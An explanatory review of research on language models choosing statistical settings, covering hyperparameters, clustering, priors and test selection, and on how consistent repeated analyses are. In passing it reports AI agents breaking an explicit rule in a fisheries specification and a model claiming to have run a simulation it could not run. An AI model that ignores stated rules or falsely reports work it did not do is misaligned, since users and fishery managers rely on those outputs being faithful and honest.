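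A language model can name a value without testing it on the user's data. That value reflects what tends to work on similar data. The user gets no estimate of its error, no comparison with other values and no indication of whether the choice matters. *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), which studies how to start a search well, notes that suggestions made in a single pass are often unreliable when the best value of one setting depends on the others in complex ways. An agent could avoid the problem by running cross-validation itself, which takes a few lines of code.

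### Suggestions made from a summary of the data

*LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection* (Attia El Hili, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) measured how good such untried suggestions are. The first tests used ridge regression on synthetic data, for which the best λ could be calculated. Each task was to separate two groups of points. The language model saw each group's size, average position and the correlation between its two coordinates, then picked λ from eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000.

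A formula gave the expected error L for every λ, so the researchers could score each choice by its regret:

regret = L(chosen λ) − L(best λ)

If a model misclassifies 12% of new points with the chosen λ and 10% with the best λ, the regret is 2 percentage points. Regret is a fairer measure than the distance between the two values of λ, because sometimes a tenfold change in λ hardly affects the error.

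The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models with freely available weights, and put between 1 and 100 solved tasks in the prompt. They compared the models with two simple methods, one that took a kind of average of the best λ values in the solved tasks and ignored the new task, and a small statistical model that predicted λ from the task's description. Only the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, consistently beat both methods, and its lead grew with more solved tasks. The three smaller models did about as well as the simple methods. This is encouraging for large models, but a non-expert with one spreadsheet has no solved tasks to include in the prompt.

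The main experiment used 22 prediction competitions from the website Kaggle. The language model was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. It received a short summary of each dataset instead of the data itself. The summary listed what to predict, the error measure, the number of rows, the numbers of numeric and categorical columns, any missing values, and figures such as the outcome's mean and skewness. From this, DeepSeek-R1 proposed ten prediction models with all their settings. It could choose from four model families, three built from decision trees and one a neural network, and had to use setting values from a fixed list. The researchers trained all ten models and blended their predictions. The score is the percentage of competition entries that the blend beat on hidden test data.

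| How the ten models were chosen | Entries beaten (%) |
|---|---|
| Language model, shown settings that worked on other tasks | 72.7 |
| Language model, no past examples | 70.4 |
| Random picks from settings that worked on other tasks | 70.0 |
| Automated search, family picked at random each time | 65.7 |
| Automated search, favouring families that scored well | 62.9 |
| Automated search within one family | 61.8 |
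| Blend from a far longer search, for reference | 77.7 |

Without examples, the language model did no better in practice than random picks from settings that had worked elsewhere. Much of its success may therefore come from knowing values that generally work well. Giving it past examples improved its score by about two points, which suggests some ability to match settings to a dataset.

The automated searches in the table were at a disadvantage because their ten tries ran out before the software began to use its earlier scores. The software begins with random tries, one more than the number of settings, and each family had between 9 and 14 settings. In a follow-up on six of the datasets, two of the searches ran for 50 tries and generally needed many more than ten to match the language model. DeepSeek-R1 may also have had an advantage, because the summary included the competition's name and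 the model's training data may have contained public solutions.

Attia El Hili and colleagues report weaker results on small datasets and on very wide ones, which have many columns for their number of rows. On a dataset from the carmaker Mercedes with 376 columns and 4,209 rows, the language model beat 36.4% of entries without past examples and only 17.8% with them, while the long search beat 59.4%. On a concrete-strength dataset with 5,407 rows, the language model beat about 74% with or without examples, but the search that picked families at random beat 88.8%. But on the widest dataset, which had 1,776 columns and 3,751 rows, the language model with examples beat 97.5% of entries, more than any other method. Even the smallest dataset had 1,235 rows, so the experiment gives little evidence about a spreadsheet of 40 patients.

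### Language models against automated search

Studies from 2026 compared language models with standard search software, giving both the same number of tries or the same computing time. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to ordinary spreadsheets. It tested Claude Haiku on eight datasets on subjects such as credit, spam and customer churn. After each try, the model received the scores so far and proposed new settings. The table gives the best cross-validation accuracy found so far, averaged over the datasets.

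| Method | 1 try | 5 tries | 12 tries | 40 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% | not run on all datasets |
| Random search | 83.7% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 86.3% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

Haiku seems to start with a large lead because its first try was a fixed default, a random forest of 100 decision trees. The researchers' program scored this default before contacting the language model. Earlier systems of this kind also start from a default, so studies of them may have credited the model with the default's success. Haiku's own proposals improved on the default by 0.40 percentage points in cross-validation but not on held-out data, where the difference was −0.01 points. When random search started from the same default, Haiku led by 0.20 points after two tries, had no lead after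 five and was 0.37 points behind after twelve.

On seven of the eight datasets, the default, Haiku and the full-budget searches were about equally accurate on held-out data. A non-expert with data like these would lose little by accepting Haiku's suggestion or just using the default. On the eighth, a four-class dataset called vehicle, the default reached 73.5% and Haiku 73.3%, but random search reached 82.4%. Even with 40 tries, Haiku kept proposing sensible-looking settings close to familiar ones and didn't find the better ones. A user couldn't have told from its answers that accuracy could be nine points higher.

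Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the test with seven language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max reached 82.0% on the vehicle dataset, while the other five, including GPT-5-chat, scored between 73% and 75%. Stronger models may search more widely, but one dataset is weak evidence for that.

Other researchers have also found language models staying close to familiar values. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for tuning 14 settings used to train a small language model, with 24 hours of computing each. The error measure started at about 0.991. The best classical method lowered it to 0.9768 and random search to 0.9873, but a language model proposing values for the same 14 settings lowered it only to 0.9904, and its proposals barely changed from one try to the next. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026)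 reports that, in tuning a tree-based prediction program, a classical method found unconventional settings that the language model would not have proposed, though the classical method's average advantage was slight.

Some language-model methods also made poor use of the results of their earlier tries. In Ferreira and colleagues' test, many combinations of settings crashed because they needed too much memory. Two language-model methods crashed in 48% and 61% of tries, although at least one of them had access to a record of which earlier tries had failed. Random search crashed in 56%, and the best classical method in 11%. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the best classical method at 0.9770, but only when it could rewrite the training code as well as change the settings. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which classical software ran the search and Opus 4.6 proposed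 about 30% of the tries. With a smaller language model, raising its share to 80% made the hybrid worse than the classical software alone.

Newer models are better at searching. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, asked Claude Opus 5 to find the highest point of well-known mathematical test functions, showing it only the values at points it had already tried. With 120 tries each, it beat Bayesian optimisation on most of the tasks. The researchers then disguised the functions by swapping, flipping and stretching the inputs and rescaling the outputs. Bayesian optimisation did as well as before, but Opus 5 did worse, especially on functions with more inputs. Its written reasoning showed that it had recognised some of the original functions and recalled where their peaks were, which it could not do with a user's own dataset. Opus 5 was still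 competitive on the disguised versions, so the earlier results probably understate what current models can do. However, none of these studies tested a model this recent on the settings of an ordinary statistical analysis.

A good first guess helps more when each try is slow. *FinHardBench* (2026) covers chip design, where each try requires a full run of slow layout software. With 24 tries, two language models were the only methods to find the best of 432 designs in all five repeats. One classical method needed 48 tries to do this and Bayesian optimisation needed 96. Fitting a ridge regression to a few hundred rows takes a fraction of a second, so someone with a small spreadsheet has little reason to accept a guess when the language model could write code to search for good settings.

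### Clustering, where a bad setting leaves no trace

Every search so far needed a score, which the analyst could get by comparing predictions with outcomes. Clustering sorts rows into groups when nobody has recorded the correct groups, so the analyst has no outcomes to compare with. The common k-means method places k centres among the data, assigns each row to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats. The user or the language model must choose k. If k is five, k-means will divide pure noise into five groups just as it would divide real customer types, and the coloured chart may look convincing in both cases.

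Analysts often fall back on scores that measure how compact and separate the groups are. The silhouette coefficient compares a row's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average silhouette over all rows approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups. Suppose eight customers made 1, 2, 5, 6, 21, 22, 25 and 26 purchases last year. Two groups score 0.85 and four groups of two score only 0.75, but a shop that wants to treat people who buy once or twice differently from those who buy five or six times needs four groups. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a paper on sorting texts by topic, calls clustering "a problem with no single right answer", and its system lets users state their purpose and a range for the number of groups.

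In *Can a Vision-Language Model Tune Clustering In Context?*, Ranatunga, Goulart and Papalexakis (2026) tested whether a model that reads images can judge clusters from a plot, as people often do. They showed Qwen3.5-27B 1,000 pairs of plots from five kinds of synthetic data, asked which clustering was better, and checked its answers against the silhouette score. Its answers almost always agreed with the score when the data had a few clear groups, even overlapping ones, but agreed much less often when the data had many small groups or noise. When the model rated single plots from 1 to 10, its ratings rose with the silhouette score for clear groups, had almost no relation to it for many small groups and evenly spread noise, and fell as the score rose for bell-shaped noise.

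The researchers then let the model choose k, look at the resulting plot and try again until it gave a rating of at least 8 or stopped making progress. It averaged fewer than five tries and came fairly close to the silhouette scores of grid search, which needed 18 tries for most of the data and 58 for the data with many small groups. It stopped soonest on evenly spread noise and on many small groups, where its ratings had been nearly uninformative, so a quick, confident finish is not evidence of a good k. The study is small, and real datasets usually have more columns than a plot can show. The silhouette score is also a debatable standard for noise, which contains no true groups, so disagreeing with it there may not be a mistake.

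Scores like the silhouette can fail in related tasks. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of such scores for outlier detection, the search for unusual rows without labelled examples. In that analysis, choosing a method and its settings by these scores was not significantly better than choosing at random.

A language model's knowledge of the subject may help to choose settings where the geometry of the data does not. Biologists who group cells by gene activity must set a resolution, which determines how finely the cells are divided. *HypoGeneAgent* (2025) uses a language model to describe what the genes in each group do, then favours resolutions at which the descriptions agree within a group and differ between groups. This recovered the known effects of experimental changes to genes better than the silhouette score, which uses only the distances between cells. Most users of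 clustering have no comparable known effects to check their results against.

Language models may also choose a number without giving a reason. Principal component analysis condenses many columns into a few components, and the analyst must decide how many to keep. In 2025 tests of OpenAI models, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, sent one request for this analysis 100 times. Only 16% of the answers justified the number of components, but 99% properly handled the scaling of the columns, which the request had asked about. Rodis (2026), in *Towards automated data analysis*, had Gemini 3.0 Pro propose clustering methods to detect electricity theft, but the work included no step to optimise their settings.

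### How a confident prior changes a small study

A prior distribution raises a different difficulty. Because it comes before the data, an analyst can't simply try several priors and keep the one that fits best. The ridge example shows what is at stake. Its slope is the same as the best estimate from a Bayesian analysis with a normal prior centred on zero. If the random variation in y has variance σ² and the prior has variance τ², then

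λ = σ² / τ²

If σ² is 1, a penalty of 1 corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of 1, and a penalty of 100 corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the narrow prior, a slope beyond about 0.2 in either direction is very unlikely.

The data alone give a slope of 2.0, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 2.6. With the narrow prior, the estimate falls to 0.18 and the interval runs from about 0 to 0.37. This result looks more precise, but it excludes every value in the first interval. The same problem can occur even if the prior has the right direction. If the prior is centred on a slope m, the estimate becomes (Σxy + λm) / (Σx² + λ), so an equally narrow prior centred on 0.5 gives 0.64. With a hundred times as much data, Σxy is 2,000 and Σx² is 1,000, and even the prior centred on zero gives 1.82. An overconfident prior therefore does the most harm in small studies,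 where a good prior would also help most.

In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model for priors in two analyses. One related heart disease to six factors, including age, sex and cholesterol, and the other related the strength of concrete to its age and seven ingredients. They asked each model for a moderately informative set of priors and a wider, weakly informative set, with reasons and a level of confidence for each.

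The moderately informative priors had the right direction for every factor in the heart data, and the models also knew, for example, that cement strengthens concrete and extra water weakens it. The sizes of the effects were less reliable. To measure the mismatch, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = ∫ p̂(θ) log( p̂(θ) / p(θ) ) dθ

Here θ is the effect, p(θ) is the suggested prior and p̂(θ) describes the estimate from the data alone, including its uncertainty. Lower scores are better. The measure penalises a prior that is narrow and centred in the wrong place and, more mildly, one that is needlessly wide. In the ridge example, the prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores about 203. Widening the standard deviation to 10 lowers the score to 3.0, and a prior centred on 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.7.

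| Average divergence | Heart, moderate | Heart, weak | Concrete, moderate | Concrete, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

In the heart analysis, all three models expressed more confidence in their moderately informative priors (60% to 65%) than in their weakly informative ones, but the moderately informative set was worse for Claude and Gemini. Gemini's narrow prior for the effect of sex was the worst single prior in that analysis, with a divergence of 18. ChatGPT's moderately informative priors for concrete were far too narrow, and its weakly informative ones were so wide that they added almost no information. The wider set was better in only three of the six comparisons, so asking for it would not have been a safe rule either. ChatGPT and Gemini also centred their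 weakly informative heart priors on zero, which discarded information they evidently had about the direction of each effect.

A prior that disagrees with the data may still be right. All three models expected age to raise the risk of heart disease more than it did in this dataset, and medical research supports a strong effect of age. But 46% of the people in the dataset had heart disease, far more than in the general population, so the mismatch may come from the sample rather than the priors. A specialist could weigh these explanations, but a non-expert would see only a prior with a persuasive justification, which in some cases cites well-known studies.

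The suggested priors made no significant difference to predictive accuracy in either analysis. Riegler and colleagues expected this because both datasets were large enough to outweigh the priors. They did not test small samples, where the width of a prior can determine the conclusion. The language models they used date from 2025 or earlier.

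## How far do its choices depend on expert knowledge that someone has written down?

A few written facts or rules can change which analysis a language model chooses. But the most useful guidance usually comes from people who already know what a good analysis needs. Any mistakes in their guidance can affect everyone who relies on it.

### Where the expertise sits

Written expert knowledge can reach a model in six ways. The model learns some of it from its training text and stores it in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Users and companies can put instructions and solved examples in the prompt, and the software around the model can fetch documents for it to read. Programmers can also write rules into that software, so that the model no longer makes some of the choices. Developers can also train the model further on examples from one field.

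| Where it sits | Who put it there | Who can inspect it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Authors of the training text, and the developer who selected it | Nobody can simply read it, so people have to test the model's answers | Methods and software change after training ends |
| Instructions | The user, or the company behind the product | Users can see their own, but often not the company's | The data or software changes and nobody edits them |
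| Retrieved documents | Their authors, and whoever chose the collection | Anyone with access to the collection | Nobody adds the new edition |
| Solved examples | Whoever solved and selected them | Anyone who can see the full prompt | New data stop resembling the old cases |
| Fixed rules in software | Programmers | Anyone who can read the code | A standard changes and the code does not |
| Specialised training | Whoever labelled the training examples | People can read the labels if the developer publishes them, but must test what the model learned | The rule behind the labels changes, which requires retraining |

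In 2025, R changed how its signed-rank test handles ties. A model trained mostly on older text may still describe the previous behaviour, but giving it the current manual page would correct this without retraining.

### What a better prompt changes

Brown and Spillias, in *Prompting large language models for quality ecological statistics*, give an example of a detailed prompt from a researcher who wants to know whether the number of fish at a site depends on coral cover. The prompt says that coral cover is a percentage, that the fish figures are counts, that the surveys covered the same area at each of 49 sites, and that the sites form clusters within regions.

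Counts matter because an ordinary straight line can predict impossible values. Suppose sites with 10% coral cover average 2 fish and sites with 40% average 20. A line through these points predicts −1 fish at 5% cover. A count model such as Poisson regression instead uses

log(mean count) = a + b × coral cover

It predicts about 1.4 fish at 5% cover and can never predict a negative number.

Clusters matter because neighbouring sites tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less new information. If n sites form equal clusters of m, and two sites in the same cluster have correlation ρ, then for estimating the average number of fish they are worth about

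n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent sites. With seven regions of seven sites and a correlation of 0.5, the 49 sites are worth about 12. An analysis that ignored the regions would seem far more certain than it should.

Brown's blog, Seascapemodels, describes the tests for the version of the paper published in *Methods in Ecology and Evolution*. The researchers sent each of four prompts ten times to several models. The models never suggested a count model when given the vaguest prompt, which asked how to test the relationship between two continuous variables, but always did when given the most detailed one. The vague prompt was also slightly wrong, because a count of fish is not a continuous variable. A non-expert could easily make the same mistake, and the models evidently did not correct it.

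Another task was to write code for a distance matrix, a table of how different each pair of observations is. With a detailed prompt, every model got the right answer in 90% to 100% of runs. With a brief prompt, most runs failed, but GPT-5 Codex was still right nine times out of ten. A stronger model may therefore need less guidance, at least for some tasks.

*Prompt engineering for accurate statistical reasoning with large language models* reports a similar experiment with medical data. It tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, on two small invented trials. The first compared the blood pressure of 20 patients on a new drug with that of 20 others. Readings varied much more in the drug group, so the intended answer was Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variation. The second compared the body mass index (BMI) of two groups of 15 children. One value was extreme,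 so the intended answer was the Mann–Whitney test, which uses ranks.

The bare prompt only asked for a t-test on the first dataset and an analysis of the second. The explicit prompt told the model to check for a normal distribution and equal variance, choose a test accordingly, and report and interpret it. A third prompt turned these checks into questions and asked the model to think step by step. A hybrid prompt combined instructions with a required table of results. Microsoft Copilot scored each answer out of 4 for checking assumptions, choosing the test, completeness and interpretation, and the researcher agreed with all of its scores.

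| Prompt | Blood pressure, GPT-4.1 | Blood pressure, Claude | BMI, GPT-4.1 | BMI, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Explicit steps | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Step-by-step questions | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hybrid | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In every case, the prompt with explicit steps did at least as well as the hybrid prompt that the paper recommends. All three successful prompts mentioned the normal distribution and equal variation, so the improvement may have come from naming these assumptions rather than from any style of prompting. Claude got full marks on the BMI request with no added guidance, so a model can sometimes supply the checks itself.

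The scores also don't measure how much a poor choice would have mattered. In the blood pressure data, the ordinary t-test and Welch's version both give t = 5.3 and a p-value below 0.001, so the user would reach the same conclusion with either. In the BMI data, the choice of test determines whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value is 0.044 with the ordinary t-test, 0.0505 with Welch's test and 0.016 with the Mann–Whitney test.

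### Guidance that a non-expert cannot write

A non-expert can't write "test for equality of variances" without knowing that variances matter. According to the medical paper, explicit prompts require a solid understanding of the statistical process. Non-experts can more easily supply facts, for example that the fish figures are counts or that the sites lie in different regions. But as with Zhang and Coston's prompts, they may not know which facts to mention.

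Solved examples improved the choice of settings in Attia El Hili and colleagues' experiment, and a worked example with written rules improved GPT-4o's score on StatQA. But solved examples are no easier to supply, because novices may not have accurate ones, as Brown and Spillias note.

They suggest asking the model what further information would improve its answer, then starting a new conversation with a fuller prompt. The medical paper also found that an open question can work for simple summaries. Three models gave suitable advice when asked which measures to report for ten skewed numbers. Neither paper measured whether non-experts could get a sound choice of test using these approaches.

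Agents can miss a standard check when their instructions leave it out. Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave agents specifications several pages long for three fisheries analyses. They used four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each analysis ten times. One analysis related fish abundance to several features of coral habitat. These features were strongly collinear, meaning they rose and fell together, which makes it hard to tell which one affects the fish. The researchers deliberately left the standard check for collinearity out of the specification, and no agent ran it.

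The agents did not always follow written rules. Both Claude models repeatedly applied natural deaths to the youngest age group of fish, although the specification prohibited this. This changed the estimated catch, which fishery managers would use to set policy.

### Rules that the model writes and checks

A non-expert could instead ask the model to write down the relevant rules. *What Should an LLM Know?* tested this on software configuration, which means choosing settings for systems such as databases. The choice often involves balancing competing aims, such as speed and low memory use. The study covered 49 datasets of recorded configurations and used one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

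Each method could measure the results of only 24 configurations per trial. In most of the language-model methods, the first four were existing configurations that served as examples. The model then proposed four more, two that it expected to do well and two that it expected to do badly. Ordinary search software used the results to choose the remaining 16.

The methods differed mainly in what knowledge the model had before making its proposals. In one, the model listed the rules of the field, checked each proposal against them and revised any that broke one. Others gave it technical documents or a summary of ten extra measurements, which counted toward the same budget of 24.

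To score a configuration x, the researchers scaled each aim j from 0 to 1 and found the largest shortfall from the best recorded values:

D(x) = maxⱼ |uⱼ(x) − zⱼ|

Here uⱼ(x) is the configuration's scaled result and zⱼ is the best value. A configuration that falls short by 0.05 on speed and 0.30 on memory scores 0.30, and lower scores are better. The table also shows how often each method was in the top group, which contains the best method on a dataset and any others that the researchers' statistical procedure did not separate from it.

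| Method | Datasets in top group (of 49) | Average D |
|---|---|---|
| Model lists rules and checks its proposals | 44 | 0.1862 |
| Four examples only | 36 | 0.1959 |
| Model first analyses the trade-offs | 36 | 0.1965 |
| Model lists rules without checking | 36 | 0.1987 |
| Search software with no language model | 34 | 0.1953 |
| Summary of ten extra measurements | 33 | 0.1956 |
| Documents and summary | 33 | 0.1963 |
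| Documents | 33 | 0.1971 |
| Random choice | 23 | 0.2226 |
| Repeated splitting of the possible settings | 13 | 0.2675 |

Listing rules helped only when the model also checked its proposals. The researchers explain that a model can state a sensible rule and then break it when producing several configurations at once. With the documents, the model reached the top group on 12 of 15 datasets with fewer than six settings, but on only 9 of 17 with more than eleven. General documentation rarely covers how a dozen settings should work together.

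The researchers conclude that knowledge helps only when someone or something checks it. This goes a little beyond their evidence, because they never tested documents and checking together. The checking method also made seven calls to the model instead of one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. But each trial cost only about half a cent and took about three and a half minutes. A non-expert could easily ask for a similar check on a statistical method, though the study did not test whether that would work.

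In a second experiment, the model proposed up to ten claims about each of eight datasets, and nine specialists with 2 to 30 years of experience reviewed them by email. Of the 61 claims, they judged 47 valid, 8 in need of modification and 1 invalid, and they were unsure about 5. Most of the model's knowledge therefore looked sound, but a non-expert would not know which 23% of the claims the specialists had not judged valid.

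The invalid claim concerned two settings that protect a PostgreSQL database from corruption. The model advised keeping one on if the other was off, but the specialist said this made no sense as protection. Two specialists who reviewed the same claims about managing software projects disagreed on some of them. For example, one accepted the claim that more changes to a project's requirements raise its cost and leave teams idle, while the other said small changes might not have this effect.

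The model reached the top group on seven of the eight datasets with the specialists' rules, six with only the four examples, and five when it checked its own rules. The search software also reached the top group on seven, without a language model or any specialists. Expert review may have helped the model, but for this task a non-expert could have done about as well with the search software.

### Training a model to choose the method

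*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used specialised training instead. Its system is for engineers who need to estimate how likely a structure is to fail but have not studied reliability theory at an advanced level. The user describes the problem in words, language models choose a method and write code, and fixed software calculates the answer.

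Engineers often express the probability of failure P as a reliability index:

β = −Φ⁻¹(P)

Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. A β of 2 means a failure probability of about 2.3%, and a β of 3.5 means about 0.02%.

The model had to choose among three kinds of method. The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the boundary between safety and failure with a straight one near the most likely point of failure. It is fast but can be badly wrong if the real boundary curves strongly. Monte Carlo simulation generates random conditions and counts the failures, which takes very many trials when failure is rare. Advanced sampling methods concentrate on those rare failures.

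Jeon and colleagues wrote a rule to define the correct category. If β is above 3.5, the category is advanced sampling. Otherwise, it is FORM if FORM's β is within 5% of the simulation's, and Monte Carlo if not. They used this rule to label 150 invented problems, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to predict the label from the problem's description, and tested the model on 20 new problems.

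| Model | All 20 problems | 8 FORM | 6 Monte Carlo | 6 advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 8 (40%) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger model, no special training | 10 (50%) | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Small model after training | 13 (65%) | 7 | 4 | 2 |

All three models had the rule in their prompts, but the two without special training still chose FORM for most problems. A program that always answered "FORM" would also have scored 40%. The rule was hard to apply because it depends on β, which nobody knows before running the analysis. The model had to judge from the description how rare failure was likely to be, and training seems to have helped. But 20 problems are too few to be sure, and the improvement over the same model before training was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). The test did not include leading commercial models.

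Leaving the calculation to fixed software had a clearer benefit. When the larger Gemma model answered without running code, its estimates of the failure probability had a median error of 76.6%, compared with 3.8% for the full system. One of these answers included the words "Running this simulation yields the following approximate values", although the model could not run simulations.

Fixed software can still give a dangerous answer if the model chooses the wrong method. For a bridge girder, the full system chose the first-order reliability method (FORM) and estimated a failure probability of 0.12%, while the simulation gave 2.3%, about 19 times as high.

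### Common errors, missing facts and bad rules

Some written knowledge is wrong because a whole field has repeated the same error. Brown and Spillias list several examples from ecology, such as applying methods meant for independent samples to measurements taken over time. Models learn from papers that contain these errors, and Seascapemodels reports that agents default to the most common method in their training data.

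Expert prompts can pass on debatable conventions too. The medical prompts told the model to test for equal variation before choosing a t-test. Many statisticians would use Welch's test without checking first, because the check can miss unequal variation in a small sample. R also uses Welch's test by default. A model could therefore get full marks for running a check that an expert might skip.

Other gaps concern facts that no textbook or manual contains. In the medical paper's invented trial of children, one child had a BMI of 52.3 and the next highest was 33.8. In a real trial, 52.3 could be a typing error for 25.3, like the 200 in R's t-test example, and only someone with access to the original records could tell. None of the four prompts told the model to ask. Brown and Spillias say that AI assistants tend to start answering at once, while an experienced human consultant asks many questions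 first.

A rule can also contain its author's mistake. By Jeon and colleagues' rule, six of the 20 test problems needed advanced sampling, but in three of those six, FORM's β was within 0.5% of the reference value. In the simplest, which compares a structure's strength with its load, FORM gave 4.160 and the reference was 4.157. Under the rule, FORM is the wrong choice for that problem, even though it also takes far less computation than advanced sampling.

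That mistake mostly wastes computing time, and the researchers note that others can change the rule and retrain the model, but a non-expert would have no reason to do so. If a rule wrongly allowed FORM for structures like the bridge girder, every user who relied on that rule could receive the same falsely reassuring estimate.

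## Does the same request give the same analysis twice?

Repeating a request often gives a different analysis. A language model may clean the data differently or measure the same thing in another way, and sometimes this changes the conclusion. Consistency is how often repeated runs, or different users with the same data and question, get the same analysis and conclusion. It tends to be higher when the question defines exactly what to measure than when it uses a word such as "volume" that could mean several things. Human experts also disagree with each other, so a fair test compares the consistency of language models with that of experts rather than with perfect agreement.

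### How often human analysts disagree

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each claim as they thought best. In all, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. On 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original. If each reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all five analysts would agree with the original on only about 22 claims. So some claims probably hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depend heavily on the analyst. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments were confirmed by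 every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies.

The reanalyses varied more in the size of the effect than in the conclusion. The researchers measured effect size with Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original d, and 57% came within 0.20. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 0.05 in d is half a point.

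Analysts who rated their own expertise higher agreed with the original papers no more often, so lack of skill does not seem to explain the disagreement. However, the analysts had those papers, which may have led some to follow the published method and others to look for something new. In *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, project co-leader Balázs Aczél says the findings do not discredit earlier research. He adds that ignoring this kind of variation can create false confidence in a conclusion.

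### The same model, asked again

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested what happens when the same request is repeated. They used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The prompt gave the task either all at once or in five steps. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. They ran each combination of model, prompt and temperature ten times, for 480 attempts in total.

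The data were 3,718 records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The model had to combine 12 yearly files, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year, test whether the rate was related to the number of appointments, and draw a chart. The instructions were about as detailed as a manager's note to a junior analyst.

Cui and Alexander measured consistency as the share of the ten runs that gave the most common output. This share can overstate how often two users would get the same result. If six runs give result A, two give B, one gives C and one gives D, the consistency rate is 60%, but two different runs picked at random would match only 36% of the time.

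Cui and Alexander found that runs with identical settings could differ, even at temperature zero. They chart the rate for each combination but give no overall figure. The models' outputs matched a human analyst's least often in the earlier steps of identifying reappointments and adding them up, and more often in the regression. Some runs left out files, and others differed in how they read the years, sorted tied records or handled records with no department.

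The instructions had gaps. Under them, the model had to mark a person as reappointed if the same name, position and department had appeared before. But the files began in 2013 and already had a column of official reappointment flags. A person first appointed in 2010 and reappointed in 2013 would already be flagged as reappointed on their first appearance in the files. The instructions did not specify whether to keep that flag, and the choice affects the department's reappointment rate.

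The estimates fell into clusters, as they would if the models were following a few distinct paths. The slope varied in size and sign. In most runs it was not statistically significant, which agreed with the human analysis, but a few runs with the single prompt gave a t-statistic large enough to suggest a real relationship. Most users would therefore have reached the same conclusion, but a few would have reached a different one with no sign that their run was unusual.

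This was one task on one dataset, and the models, unlike agents, could not run their code and correct it. But researchers who use agents to check published work face the same uncertainty. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) analyzed each paper once, and acknowledges that another run might have listed different choices and reached different results.

Ni and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh ran each of 41 questions from undergraduate statistics courses 100 times. They scored every answer from 0 to 3 on whether the model finished, the result was right and the code ran. They calculated the standard deviation of each question's 100 scores and scaled it from 0 to 1, where 0 means every run got the same score and 1 means about half the runs succeeded completely and the rest failed completely.

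For GPT-4o, instability was 0 on easy data-preparation questions, 0.66 on medium ones and 0.81 on hard ones. It reached 0.99 on medium questions about charts and 1.00 on hard questions about prediction models, where Ni and colleagues describe a single run as "close to a coin toss". GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the other models they tested were also old by the time the study appeared in November 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how unstable current models are. The rise in instability with difficulty is more likely to last, because harder questions involve more steps and two runs can differ at each one.

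### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each candidate token a score s, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose the next word could be "paired", with a score of 2, or "independent", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "paired" 73% of the time. At 0.3, it does so 97% of the time. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at zero, and the software takes the word with the highest score instead. In principle, the same request should then always give the same answer.

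The same request may not give the same analysis twice, partly because computers round their calculations. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A company's servers often process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the servers add numbers. If two candidate words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the analysis then depends on that word.

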